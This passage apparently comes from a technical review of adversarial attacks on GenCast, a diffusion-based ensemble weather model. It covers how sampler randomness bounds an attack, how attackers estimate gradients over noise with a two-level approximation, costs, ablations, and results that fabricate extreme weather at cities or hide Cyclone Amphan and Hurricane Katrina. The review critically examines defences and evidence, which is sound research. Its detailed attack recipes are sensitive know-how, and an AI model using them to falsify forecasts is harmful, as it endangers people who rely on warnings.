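Keeping the noise secret adds little protection. If the attacker knew the noise of all 50 members, the best average effect would be bG√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/50), which is 31% of bG, compared with 28% without that knowledge. Most of the protection comes from the members responding differently to the same change, because the attacker has to use one perturbation for all 50.

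The value 0.08 comes from image purifiers, and GenCast's could be quite different. At short lead times its members are still similar, so their gradients should be similar too, and the randomness should hinder an attacker only slightly. As the members drift apart, ρ should fall.

### A limit on how much an event probability can change

Randomness also limits the attack in another way, which we can derive by applying the data-processing inequality, a general theorem, to the structure of GenCast. The derivation uses no measurements of the model.

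The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. By the data-processing inequality, passing samples from both distributions through the same random procedure cannot increase this distance.

The clean and attacked forecasts start from inputs that are certain to differ, so V is 1. V is still 1 at the second 12-hour step, which takes one of the perturbed analyses as an input. At 24 hours, both inputs to the next step are sampled states, and the clean and attacked distributions may overlap. From then on, both forecasts follow the same procedure with the same noise distribution, so V cannot grow.

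Samples from two distributions with total variation distance V can be paired so that a fraction 1 − V of the pairs are identical. If the clean and attacked members are paired this way by their states at 12 and 24 hours, and both members of each pair receive the same noise from then on, the pairs that are identical at those times stay identical to day 15. At most a fraction V of the pairs can ever differ, so the attack cannot change the probability of any later event by more than V.

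The theorem's limit is consistent with the growth of small errors in weather forecasts because the ensemble's spread grows with them. If the attack shifts a wind by 1 cm/s when the members' spread is 10 cm/s, and both then grow a hundredfold, the shift is 1 m/s and the spread is 10 m/s, so the clean and attacked distributions overlap as much as before. A deterministic model has no spread, so its clean and attacked forecasts generally do not overlap and the theorem gives no limit.

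The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the two starting analyses, that GenCast draws fresh noise at each step independently of the weather, and that the centre runs the same model whatever the input. These conditions match GenCast's design and the attack that Imgrund and colleagues describe. The derivation does not give the size of V at 24 hours, and whether randomness protects the forecast depends on that size.

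### The limit for a normal distribution

Suppose that the clean forecast at 24 hours varies normally and independently in N directions, where a direction is some pattern of weather across the map, and that the attack shifts the mean by s standard deviations in each of them without changing the spread. The shifts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, to a total of s√N, and

V = 2Φ(s√N / 2) − 1

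where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each direction. Its last column takes an event that has a 2.3% probability in the clean forecast and gives the highest probability that the attack could raise it to.

| Directions shifted | Total shift (standard deviations) | Largest change in any event probability | Highest possible probability of a 2.3% event |
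|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 10 | practically 1 | practically 100% |

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one quantity would go unnoticed in a 50-member ensemble, because the standard error of the mean is 0.14 standard deviations. But a storm may depend on many quantities at once. If it forms when the sum of 1,000 independent quantities exceeds some threshold, shifting each by 0.1 standard deviations moves the sum by 100, about three times its standard deviation of 32. With ten such quantities, the attack can change probabilities only slightly in absolute terms, but it can still double the probability of a rare event.

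If all the values in GenCast's state on the 1° grid varied independently, shifting each by a thousandth of a standard deviation would allow V to reach 0.76. Real weather is strongly correlated between neighboring grid points, which can make V smaller or larger. V is smaller when a smooth perturbation moves the forecast along large patterns that already vary a lot between members, and larger when a perturbation pushes it into patterns that hardly vary, because the shift is then large compared with the spread.

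The theorem therefore rules out very little for a model of GenCast's size. The published attack gives a better idea of V, because V is at least as large as any change the attack causes in an event's probability. If an attack raises the median of the full forecast distribution past a threshold that the clean forecast had a 2% chance of exceeding, V is at least 0.48. At their largest budget, Imgrund and colleagues raised the median wind of five members by about 30 m/s on average. Five members are too few to give an exact value of V, but that shift is far larger than the usual spread of wind in a two-day forecast. V was therefore probably close to 1 in most of those cases, even though every member included noise.

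### Long lead times

Randomness protects a forecast that reaches far enough ahead. As the lead time grows, a good ensemble loses its dependence on its starting state and approaches climatology, the distribution of weather that is normal for a place and time of year. An attacked ensemble does the same if the model is stable. Once both have reached climatology, no perturbation within the budget can change an event probability.

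The data-processing inequality guarantees only that V does not grow. V shrinks at a given step only if some of the pairs that still differ become identical. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise makes 5% of those pairs identical in each 12-hour step. Imgrund and colleagues targeted weather two days ahead, two steps after the 24-hour mark, when V would still be 90% of its original value. At day 15, after 28 steps, it would be 24%.

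An attack's effect fades as the forecast becomes less dependent on the model's input, but the forecast also becomes less useful. Once it reaches climatology, it contains no more information than a table of averages and can't support decisions such as whether to evacuate a town. Slowly changing quantities, such as sea surface temperature, depend on the input for longer, so attacks on them might also last longer.

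Randomness compares more favourably with a deterministic model at long lead times. Such a model produces a single weather map for day 15 however uncertain the weather is, and that map can be extremely sensitive to the starting state. An attacker could therefore steer the map even when an ensemble would already show a wide spread of possibilities.

### A cyclone that hits or misses

Small differences in steering winds can determine whether a cyclone approaching a coast strikes a city or turns away. Suppose the cyclone strikes the city when a steering index is above zero, and the index varies between ensemble members with a standard deviation of one.

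A deterministic forecast with the index at −0.1 shows a miss, and a perturbation of just over 0.1 turns it into a hit. In an ensemble centred on −0.1, the same perturbation raises the probability of a hit from 46% to about 50%. Near the boundary, randomness therefore replaces an abrupt change of forecast with a change of about four percentage points. This is probably the best case for randomness as a protection, and it holds only while the shift is small compared with the ensemble's spread. A shift of two standard deviations would raise the probability from 46% to 97%.

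V limits how many members can change their outcome, but not how far each of them moves. If the index is centred on zero and an attack shifts it by half a standard deviation, the chance of a hit rises from 50% to 69%, and 19% of the members change from a miss to a hit. If the two landfalls are 600 km apart, those members each move by 600 km and the others hardly move. The mean landfall moves by about 115 km, to a place where there may be no storm in any member.

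The attacker should concentrate the budget on members near the boundary, because only those can change sides. A perturbation that moves every member a little wastes some of the budget on storms that are certain to hit or miss anyway. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with purifiers, where averaging the gradient over all draws weakens the attack, so they concentrate on the vulnerable draws.

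The spread of the tracks usually shrinks as landfall approaches, as it did in GenCast's forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis. While the tracks are widely scattered, a shift of a given distance is small compared with the spread and moves few members across the line between a hit and a miss. The same shift is large compared with the spread once the tracks are close together, but it may still move none of them across if they all lie far from that line. An attack on a hit-or-miss forecast should work best in between, when the members have begun to agree but their tracks are still close to the line.

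## How an attack is optimised over random noise

An attacker who cannot know the sampler noise can still look for the perturbation that works best on average over it. Let F(X, ε) again be GenCast's forecast from the analyses X with sampler noise ε, and let A be the loss, a number that gets smaller as the forecast gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

minimise E[A(F(X + δ, ε))] over all δ within the budget

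where E is the average over random draws of ε. The usual method is to start from δ = 0, calculate the gradient of the average loss, change δ a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. For GenCast the gradient is hard to get, because there are endlessly many possible draws and a two-day forecast from a single draw takes more than 150 calls to the denoiser.

### From a region and a variable to a loss

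Imgrund and colleagues build the loss from two functions. One selects the grid points of a region, and the other turns the weather at those points into a single number. In their example for London, the region runs from 51° to 52° north and from 1° west to 1° east, which is six points on the 1° grid. The wind speed at each point is √(u² + v²), where u is the eastward and v the northward wind. The loss is minus the lowest of the six speeds, so minimising the loss strengthens the wind where it is weakest and makes the whole area windy.

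An attack with a different aim only has to optimise a different number. For Hurricane Katrina, Imgrund and colleagues lowered the wind at the forecast landfall and raised it at another place. To reduce rain, Ueyama and colleagues used the average 12-hour rainfall in a box extending 2° to each side of the target point.

These losses push the forecast as far as the budget allows. An attacker who wants a forecast wind w of exactly 20 m/s could use (w − 20)² instead. The average of this loss over the noise is (mean of w − 20)² plus the variance of w, so minimising it narrows the ensemble as well as shifting it towards 20 m/s. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare the target with the average forecast instead of with each sample, so their loss does not constrain the spread. However, the optimiser then needs several forecasts per update to estimate the average.

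None of these losses is an event probability. A loss for the probability of wind above 20 m/s would be −1 for a member above that speed and 0 for any other. Its gradient is zero for practically every draw, because a tiny change in δ almost never moves a member across the threshold. An attacker could replace the jump with a smooth step such as 1/(1 + e^(20 − w)), where w is the member's wind speed. Its slope is 0.25 at 20 m/s but only 0.0003 at 12 m/s, so in an ensemble centred on 12 m/s most draws would contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Pushing up the wind speed itself gives a usable gradient on every draw and also raises the event probability.

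### Why the exact gradient costs so much

Backpropagation calculates the gradient of a neural network by running the calculation forwards, then going through it in reverse to work out how much each intermediate value affected the result. One backward pass gives the effect of every input at once. The two analyses hold more than ten million values at 1°, so testing the inputs one at a time would take more than ten million forecasts. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the program has to keep them in memory or compute them again.

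Imgrund and colleagues attack forecasts two days ahead, made in four 12-hour steps. Each step takes 40 denoiser calls, so computing an exact gradient means backpropagating through 160 calls in sequence. They describe this as computationally prohibitive, and as infeasible in their conference slides. GenCast's developers avoided the same difficulty in training by training on one call at a time.

### Estimating the gradient of an average

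Dang-Nhu and colleagues dealt with a smaller version of the problem in 2020, using networks that forecast one value at a time. At each step the network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and the program draws the next value from it and feeds that value back to the network as input. The distribution of the whole sequence has no simple formula, so they had to estimate its averages, and the gradients of those averages, from samples. They compared two estimators.

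The reparametrisation estimator differentiates through the sample with the noise held fixed. One writes each draw as

y = μ + ση

where η is a standard normal random number that does not depend on the input. For a given η, y is an ordinary function of the perturbation, and backpropagation gives its gradient. The average of these gradients over many draws of η estimates the gradient of the average. GenCast's forecast F(X, ε) already has this form, with ε in the role of η.

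The score-function estimator leaves the samples where they are and works out how the perturbation changes their probabilities:

∇E[χ(y)] = E[χ(y) ∇log q(y | x + δ)]

Here χ is the statistic under attack and q is the probability density that the model gives to the sample y. The formula doesn't need the gradient of χ, so it also works for a yes-or-no event, but its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

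Suppose the wind forecast has mean 12 m/s and standard deviation 4 m/s, and one unit of perturbation raises the mean by 1 m/s without changing the standard deviation. The gradient of the average wind is then 1, and the reparametrisation estimator gives exactly 1 on every draw. The score-function estimator gives y(y − 12)/16, which is 1 on average but has a standard deviation of 3.3, so getting within 10% of the true value would take about 1,100 draws. A common remedy, subtracting the mean from χ first, would reduce this to about 200.

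In the share-trading experiment, the reparametrisation attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack at a perturbation size of 0.1. A perturbation of that size could, for example, change one price in the sequence by 10%. The reparametrisation attack also made the model underestimate electricity use by a wider margin. Dang-Nhu and colleagues used 50 samples per gradient and 1,000 updates, so one attack simulated 50,000 futures. When they varied the number of samples per gradient but kept the total constant, they found a trade-off between the attack's convergence speed and its final loss.

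The score-function estimator is also a problem for diffusion models because it needs the density q. The networks that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked calculate q as they generate a forecast, but a diffusion model draws samples without calculating their probability. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that computing this probability is impractical for diffusion models. Later attacks on such models have therefore differentiated through the denoiser.

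### Drawing new noise at every update

Holding the noise fixed while calculating one gradient is harmless. Holding it fixed for the whole optimisation would tune the perturbation to that one draw. Dang-Nhu and colleagues averaged 50 samples in every gradient, but an attacker can also take a single new draw at each update and let the updates do the averaging:

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ − α ∇A(F(X + δₖ, εₖ))

where α is the step size and εₖ is new at every update k. Over many updates, the parts of the gradients that all draws share add up and the rest partly cancels, as it does in an ensemble mean.

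We can estimate how many draws this takes with the assumptions of the previous section, that the effects are proportional to the perturbation and that the gradients of two members have correlation ρ. A perturbation that points along the average of K independent gradients achieves the following fraction of the best possible average effect:

√(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K))

| Gradients averaged | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.5 |
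|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 71% |
| 10 | 68% | 95% |
| 50 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | practically 100% |

GenCast's ρ is probably higher than 0.08 two days ahead, but even at 0.08, 50 draws are enough to find most of the effect a single perturbation can have on the whole ensemble. The estimate does not account for the gradient changing with δ, and it weights all updates equally.

Imgrund and colleagues use this approach, although their formula contains no average. In their pseudocode, the attack calls the function that approximates the forecast once per update, and each call draws starting noise and noise levels for each 12-hour step. They say they chose 50 updates to keep the deviation robust to the randomness of the forecast.

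### One random noise level

Drawing new noise deals with the average but still leaves the 160 denoiser calls. Image researchers had already found a substitute that needs less computation in diffusion training, which uses a single denoiser call at a random noise level. The gradient of that call with respect to the image is easy to compute.

Liang and colleagues optimised over random noise in AdvDM, which protects paintings from imitation by slightly altering them so that a diffusion model cannot learn their style. At each step, AdvDM draws a new noise level and new noise, adds the noise to the painting, runs the denoiser and measures its error. It then changes every value of the painting by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the error. The default is 40 steps of at most 1/255 each, with a total limit of 8/255 per value.

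They also measured how the attack's effect grows with more draws, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as generated images become less like the originals. On aeroplane photographs, the distance was 54 without an attack, 123 after 10 steps, 186 after 40 and 212 after 1,000. Forty steps produced 84% of the increase that 1,000 steps did, in 6 seconds instead of 167.

AdvDM perturbs the image that the model is learning to generate. An attack on GenCast instead perturbs the analyses, which guide the denoiser but are not denoised. The closer parallel is an attack on a diffusion policy, a robot controller that generates a sequence of movements from random noise, guided by a camera image. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) attacks such controllers by altering the camera image.

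DP-Attacker, an attack on diffusion-based controllers, starts from a bad movement that the attacker wants, such as always moving left. Each update adds random noise to that movement at a random level, measures how well the denoiser predicts the noise when given the altered image, and changes the image to improve the prediction. Removing accurately predicted noise recovers the bad movement, so the controller will tend to generate it. An attacker without a particular movement in mind can start from a good one and change the image to make the prediction worse.

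Chen and colleagues tested DP-Attacker on transformer-based robot controllers trained on ten sets of demonstrations, with 50 trials each. Random noise in the image lowered the success rate by at most ten percentage points. The targeted attack, recomputed for each new image, lowered it from between 46% and 100% to 2% or less on nine of the ten sets, and from 75% to 10% on the other.

The same shortcut suits weather less well. DP-Attacker needs a complete target to add noise to, and a robot movement is short enough to write down. An attacker who wants a storm over London in two days has no complete target weather map, and would also need one for each 12-hour step on the way. Imgrund and colleagues therefore keep the loss on the final forecast and approximate the sampler.

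### Several noise levels in order

With a single noise level, each 12-hour step of the approximation would start from random noise at that level and make one denoiser call. Imgrund and colleagues write that this works poorly because the effect of a perturbation depends on the level as well as on the starting noise. The analyses can change the output much more at high levels than at low ones, where the denoiser treats its input as a nearly finished field and makes only small corrections. The gradient therefore varies greatly from one update to the next.

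Their solution is to divide the noise levels into n intervals and draw one level from each. They use n = 2. With the settings in GenCast's preprint, one interval runs from 80 down to about 4 and the other from about 4 down to 0.03. The approximation starts from random noise at the higher level, say 20, removes noise until it reaches the lower one, say 1, and then goes to zero. If D₀ is the denoiser's first estimate and Z₀ the starting field, a simple step from level σ₀ to level σ₁ is

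Z₁ = D₀ + (σ₁/σ₀)(Z₀ − D₀)

In this example, the step keeps one twentieth of the difference between the noisy field and the estimate. The call at level 20 sets the broad weather pattern, and the call at level 1 adds detail that fits it. Each update therefore uses one level at which the analyses matter a great deal and another at which the map takes its final form.

The program repeats this for each of the four 12-hour steps, feeding each result into the next step as GenCast does. Backpropagation then goes through eight denoiser calls instead of 160.

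The approximation uses fewer noise levels than GenCast's sampler and also makes fewer denoiser calls at each level. GenCast's solver, called DPM-Solver++ 2S in the scientific machine learning library PaddleScience, calls the denoiser twice in nearly every step. Ueyama and colleagues count one call per level for the approximation. The attacker thus optimises the perturbation against a simplified forecaster and applies it to the full one. Averaging over more noise cannot remove the resulting error, because every draw goes through the same simplification. Imgrund and colleagues score the finished perturbation on five GenCast members, so their results include any loss of effectiveness from this error.

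### Projection, momentum and a falling step size

After each update, the attack brings the perturbation back within the budget by a projection. For each variable v, let μᵥ be the mean of the perturbation over all grid points, σᵥ its standard deviation, and b the budget. The projection is

Π(δ) = (δ − μᵥ) · min(b, σᵥ)/σᵥ

Suppose a variable has four grid points, the perturbation is 4, 0, 2 and 2, and the budget limits its standard deviation to 0.5. Subtracting the mean of 2 leaves 2, −2, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Multiplying by 0.5/1.41 gives 0.71, −0.71, 0 and 0, which brings the standard deviation down to the budget. If the standard deviation is already within the budget, only the mean is subtracted.

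Imgrund and colleagues require the perturbation to have a mean of zero because an attacker who controls a small part of the observations could not shift a variable over the whole globe. They limit its standard deviation to b, so a few points may change by more than b. AdvDM and DP-Attacker cap the change to each value separately. Dang-Nhu and colleagues added the size of the perturbation to the loss, ran the attack with a range of weights on that term, and kept the best result that stayed within the limit.

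The attack also applies the projection to the gradient, with a limit of 1, before using it. This keeps a single variable, or one draw with an unusually large gradient, from dominating an update. The result goes into a running average, called momentum:

mₖ = β mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β) Π₁(gₖ)

where gₖ is the new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. The update follows m instead of the latest gradient. With β = 0.9, a common choice, the average contains about as much random variation as a plain mean of 19 independent gradients. Momentum is therefore a cheap way of averaging over noise, since it reuses gradients that the attack has already paid for.

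Because m starts at zero, it is too small in the early updates, and this is usually corrected by dividing it by 1 − βᵏ. The published pseudocode has (1 − β)ᵏ instead, which is probably a misprint, because with β = 0.9 it would increase the step by another factor of ten at each update.

The step size follows a cosine curve from 2b at the first update, through about b halfway, to 0.02b at the last. A step of 2b is larger than the perturbation itself, so the first updates can replace almost everything before them. This lets the attack search widely, but each early draw can also push the perturbation in a new direction. The averaging over noise happens mostly in the later updates, when each draw changes little. The final perturbation therefore probably reflects fewer than 50 draws, and the 50-draw row of the table above is somewhat optimistic.

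### What the attack costs

One attack makes 50 updates, each with four forecast steps and two noise levels, so it needs 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 forward passes through the denoiser and 400 backward passes. With the full sampler, which calls the denoiser 40 times per forecast step, it would need 50 × 4 × 40 = 8,000 of each, 20 times as many.

Ueyama and colleagues' attack on one 12-hour step took 14.1 seconds per event for 100 forward and 100 backward passes. (Their rival method, which guides the sampling, reuses the same approximation and took 8.4 seconds.) At 0.14 seconds per pair of passes, the two-day attack would take about a minute and the exact version about 19 minutes, or somewhat longer if the program recomputed intermediate values to save memory.

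Nineteen minutes is manageable for someone attacking one forecast, but it is a bigger obstacle for researchers. Imgrund and colleagues evaluated 1,500 combinations of place, variable and budget, which at the same speed would take one graphics card about a day with the approximation and nearly three weeks with exact gradients. Memory is a harder limit, and according to their slides they chose the number of levels to keep the gradient feasible. The published attack may therefore be weaker than one a patient attacker could build. In tests of image purifiers, attacks with exact gradients and more averaging were much stronger than attacks with approximate gradients. However, gradients through a long chain of calls can vary more from draw to draw, so the same improvement isn't certain for GenCast.

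Using the settings of Dang-Nhu and colleagues would take far more computation. Fifty samples per gradient and 1,000 updates require 400,000 pairs of passes with the two-level approximation, or about 16 hours. The full sampler would require 8 million pairs, or 13 days, so the attack would finish long after a two-day forecast was out of date.

### How much each part contributes

Imgrund and colleagues repeated the attack with parts removed, on 200 of their 1,500 combinations. One variant replaces the two noise levels with a single random one, as in training. Another keeps the two levels but removes the momentum and the falling step size. The table gives each variant's average change in the forecast as a percentage of the full attack's.

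| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without momentum and falling step size | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| Single noise level | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

Using a single noise level reduces the attack's effect by more than a quarter on temperature, about two fifths on wind and two thirds on rain. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that the interplay between the approximation and the optimisation improvements is essential, but the figures fit a simpler explanation, in which each part multiplies the effect by its own factor. For rain, removing one part leaves 54.4% of the effect and removing the other leaves 33.9%. The product is 18.4%, exactly the share left without either part. The same multiplication gives 53% for wind and 67% for temperature, close to the measured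 56% and 63%.

Momentum and a falling step size mainly smooth out differences between draws. Removing them weakens the attack by only 11% for wind and 7% for temperature, so random variation in the gradient is probably a minor problem for these variables. It seems much more serious for rain, possibly because many draws produce no rain at the target, so their gradients contain little information about how to increase it.

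It is less clear why a single noise level does so badly. Its gradient varies more between updates because the level is random, but it also comes from a cruder forecast, which averaging cannot correct. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, and the single-level variant also had half the computation, 200 pairs of passes against 400. Giving the single-level attack several draws per update would be one test. If it caught up, the cause would be random variation. AdvDM's small gain between 40 and 1,000 steps suggests that it would not catch up fully, though that result comes from images and a different loss.

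No variant kept the same noise for all 50 updates, so the ablation doesn't measure how much drawing new noise helps the attack on GenCast. The evidence that new draws matter comes from image classifiers and purifiers.

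## What the attack did to GenCast's forecasts

Imgrund and colleagues tested the attack by making GenCast forecast extreme weather at randomly chosen cities and times, and by removing three real disasters from its forecasts.

### Fabricated extremes at 100 cities

Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random time in 2022, a year outside GenCast's training data. The sample ranges from mid-sized cities such as Suez and Leipzig to Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. For each city, they separately attacked the forecasts of 10-metre wind speed, 2-metre temperature and 12-hour rainfall. Each attack aimed at one grid point and altered the analyses two days before the target time.

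They repeated the attacks with logarithmically spaced budgets from 0.02% to 0.25%. Each budget is a noise increase, which measures how much the perturbation adds to the background error. The upper limit is their cautious estimate of what an attacker with one satellite could add. They tested 1,500 combinations of city, quantity and budget, which for 100 cities and three quantities implies five budgets, at roughly 0.02%, 0.04%, 0.07%, 0.13% and 0.25%.

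To define an extreme, they first used the ERA5 archive to calculate the normal value of each quantity for every place and day of the year. They then found the largest departure from normal in each year at each grid point, took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged it over the globe to get a single threshold for each quantity. Ueyama and colleagues later used the same method for rain and got a threshold of about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours.

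Imgrund and colleagues describe these events as the top 1% of measurements at each location, but their procedure is much stricter. It uses the 99th percentile of yearly maxima, which is close to the highest value in a century, whereas a location has a value in its top 1% on three or four days a year. A global threshold also fits some places badly, because a departure from normal temperature that happens occasionally in a Siberian winter may never happen in Singapore.

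On average, the attack reached the thresholds for wind and temperature at a noise increase of about 0.08%, and the threshold for rain below 0.05%. At the limit of 0.25%, it raised the wind by 30.7 m/s, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. These are averages over the cities, and the value for each city is the median of five ensemble members.

Imgrund and colleagues describe the 111 km/h wind figure as a 12-hour average comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. GenCast forecasts wind at a single moment, not a 12-hour average. The comparison is otherwise fair, because Category 1 begins at 119 km/h and 111 km/h is only the increase over the wind already in the forecast.

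Sampling error cannot explain averages this large. If the members' winds have a standard deviation of 4 m/s, the error in an average over 100 cities is about 0.3 m/s.

At the full budget, the attack changes the forecast so much that a forecaster would notice. Adding 24.6 °C to a forecast of 35 °C gives nearly 60 °C, which is hotter than any reliable measurement on Earth. The results near the thresholds are more worrying because the fabricated weather there is rare but believable.

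The effect also grows more slowly than the budget, so halving the budget would reduce the effect by less than half. If the threshold for rain is about 67 mm and the attack exceeds it with a budget below 0.05%, then five times the budget produces only about three times the rain.

### Comparison with older attacks

Imgrund and colleagues also ran AdvDM and DP-Attacker on the same targets. Within the 0.25% limit, AdvDM reached none of the thresholds for wind, rain or temperature, and DP-Attacker reached only the one for temperature. The gap between these attacks and the new one widened as the budget grew, most for rain.

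Both older attacks use a single noise level, and the new attack was also weaker when Imgrund and colleagues limited it to one. The older attacks were designed for paintings and robot controllers, so outperforming them is a weak test of the new attack. Their failure shows that attacks from other fields do not work well on GenCast unchanged, but not how close the new attack comes to the strongest one possible.

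The study has no random control, meaning an unoptimised perturbation of the same size. *FABLE* (2025), which presents an attack on other weather models, includes one. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input several times and keeps the version whose forecast comes closest to the target. This did poorly at every perturbation budget, while the gradient-based attacks came much closer. A random control on GenCast would probably do no better.

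### Why latitude matters

The attack needed more noise on average to make forecasts extreme for cities farther from the equator. The trend was statistically significant (p < 0.05) but modest, and even the most resistant places required less than 0.25% noise. Imgrund and colleagues suspect the trend comes from the latitude–longitude grid, whose points are closer together near the poles.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose that the forecast responds to the average change over some area near the target, and that n grid points cover this area. The budget b limits the standard deviation of the perturbation over all N grid points in the world, however much area each one represents. If the attacker spends the whole budget on the area, each point in it can change by

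b √(N/n)

At 60° latitude the points are twice as dense as at the equator, so n doubles and the possible change falls by a factor of √2. The attacker then needs about 1.4 times as much noise as at the equator for the same effect, and about 1.14 times as much at 40°.

Climate may also contribute. The threshold for rain is the same everywhere, and 67 mm in 12 hours is easier to produce in humid tropical air than in a dry northern winter. Imgrund and colleagues averaged the required noise over all three quantities, so the trend can't be used to separate the two causes. They propose giving the model its input on an evenly spaced mesh, like the one GenCast already uses internally, but they expect this to remove the imbalance, not the vulnerability.

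### Three disasters removed from the forecast

Imgrund and colleagues then tried to hide three historical events: Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the European heat wave of 2006 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. They perturbed the analyses two and a half days before each event's peak, when the clean forecast already predicted its location and strength correctly, with a budget of up to 0.25%. For Amphan and the heat wave, the attack lowered the forecast rain or temperature over a whole region, rather than at a single grid point as in the city experiments.

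Amphan brought strong winds, heavy rain and widespread flooding to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka. GenCast correctly forecast that the storm would intensify before landfall. After the attack, the forecast had no rain in the target region. In the maps for the days in between, the storm rains out over the ocean and weakens before it reaches land, which Imgrund and colleagues consider a plausible way for a cyclone to dissipate.

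The attack targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the extreme temperatures disappeared from the neighbouring areas too. It also overshot badly, producing forecasts of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea during a record-breaking summer. The paper suggests aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

The attack on the Katrina forecast moved the storm's track, traced by its lowest sea-level pressure, from New Orleans to the place where the attack had raised the wind. Although the attack targeted only the wind, the pressure field changed with it, as it would around a real storm.

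These cases show that the attack can produce a coherent false forecast, but they are weaker evidence of how it affects the whole ensemble. Imgrund and colleagues do not say whether the maps and the track show a median or a single member. If each shows one random member, an attack that worked on only 37% of members would still produce three successes out of three about 5% of the time.

A median map can also show no rain when every member has a cyclone, a problem that matters most for Amphan. If all five members have a cyclone with heavy rain but each puts it in a different place, every grid point is dry in at least four members, so the median there is zero. A probability map would still show a 20% chance of heavy rain over a wide area. The attack on Amphan may well have removed the storm from every member, but the median map would look the same if the attack had only scattered the tracks.

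Of the three events, only Amphan falls outside GenCast's training period. The model's clean forecasts of Katrina and the 2006 heat wave may therefore be better than its forecasts of similar new events, and it is unclear whether that makes the attack easier or harder.

### The rerun on 219 rain events

The closest thing to a second test of the attack is work by Ueyama and colleagues on reducing extreme rain, a goal of the Japanese government's Moonshot programme for 2050. Like an attacker trying to hide a storm, they search for a small change to the weather state that lowers the forecast rain.

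AOWF, their version of the attack, is more restricted than the original. It changes only the temperature and wind in one of GenCast's two input states. They left humidity alone because the sea quickly replaces any moisture removed from the air above it. The attack aimed to reduce the rain 12 hours later in a box of five by five grid points.

They set the budget to 0.07 "in normalized units" and say this follows the original code, but they do not define the unit. If it is the standard deviation of the background error, the budget matches the 2025 study's 0.25%, because adding independent noise with 0.07 times that standard deviation multiplies the total standard deviation by √(1 + 0.07²), or about 1.0025.

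They compared AOWF with a method of their own, which adjusts the diffusion sampler instead of optimising a perturbation directly. The method uses the sampling run that generates the input state. At each noise level i the denoiser gives an estimate Ẑᵢ of the clean field, and the method changes it to

Z̃ᵢ = Ẑᵢ − λ ∇L(Ẑᵢ)

Here L is the average rain in the target box 12 hours later, according to the fast approximate forecast, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The sampler then continues from the adjusted estimate. Each later denoising step can fit the adjustment into a consistent weather map, which an ordinary attack cannot do. The perturbation is the difference between the states generated with and without guidance.

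The table gives the average results. The GraphCast columns come from the transfer test.

| Method | Rain removed, GenCast | Extreme points brought below the threshold, GenCast | Rain removed, GraphCast | Extreme points brought below the threshold, GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOWF | 95% | 100% | 48% | 81% |
| Guidance, λ = 1,000 | 31% | 78% | 15% | 43% |
| Guidance, λ = 2,500 | 54% | 94% | 30% | 67% |
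| Guidance, λ = 5,000 | 72% | 99.7% | 43% | 81% |
| Guidance, λ = 7,500 | 80% | 100% | 51% | 87% |
| Guidance, λ = 10,000 | 85% | 100% | 56% | 89% |

AOWF was the strongest method on GenCast, but the strongest guidance worked better than AOWF on GraphCast. The guided perturbations were also smaller than AOWF's in both temperature and wind. Ueyama and colleagues take the better transfer as a sign that guidance produces physically sensible changes. Better transfer is also a security problem, because an attacker without the target model's weights could compute a guided perturbation on a public model and add it to the analysis.

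GraphCast normally takes two states six hours apart, but as Ueyama and colleagues describe their test, they gave it GenCast's two states, which are 12 hours apart. The unusual input could have changed how strongly GraphCast responded to every method.

### Was AOWF's damage elsewhere real?

Ueyama and colleagues also measured how much each method changed rainfall everywhere outside the target box. AOWF changed it far more, and they conclude that it distorts the whole forecast. They appear to measure rain in metres, judging by their threshold, so the table converts their errors to millimetres per 12 hours.

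| Method | Root-mean-square change, GenCast | Mean absolute change, GenCast | Root-mean-square change, GraphCast | Mean absolute change, GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOWF | 1.60 mm | 0.435 mm | 0.19 mm | 0.029 mm |
| Guidance, λ = 1,000 | 0.09 mm | 0.003 mm | 0.08 mm | 0.025 mm |
| Guidance, λ = 10,000 | 0.34 mm | 0.010 mm | 0.20 mm | 0.029 mm |

These figures depend on whether the compared forecasts used the same sampler noise, which Ueyama and colleagues do not say. The world's average rainfall is roughly 1.4 mm in 12 hours, so two GenCast members with separate noise would surely differ by much more than 0.003 mm on average. The guided forecasts therefore almost certainly shared their noise with the standard ones.

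AOWF's mean change of 0.435 mm is nearly a third of the average rainfall, about what separate noise might produce. The same perturbation changed GraphCast's rain by only 0.029 mm, no more than guidance did. AOWF optimises the perturbation for rain in the target box, so there is little reason for it to have a large effect on the other side of the world in one model and almost none in the other. The AOWF forecasts may have used different noise from the standard forecasts, in which case much of the apparent damage is ordinary variation between members. GenCast could also be more sensitive than GraphCast to small global noise. A second clean forecast with new noise would show which explanation is right.

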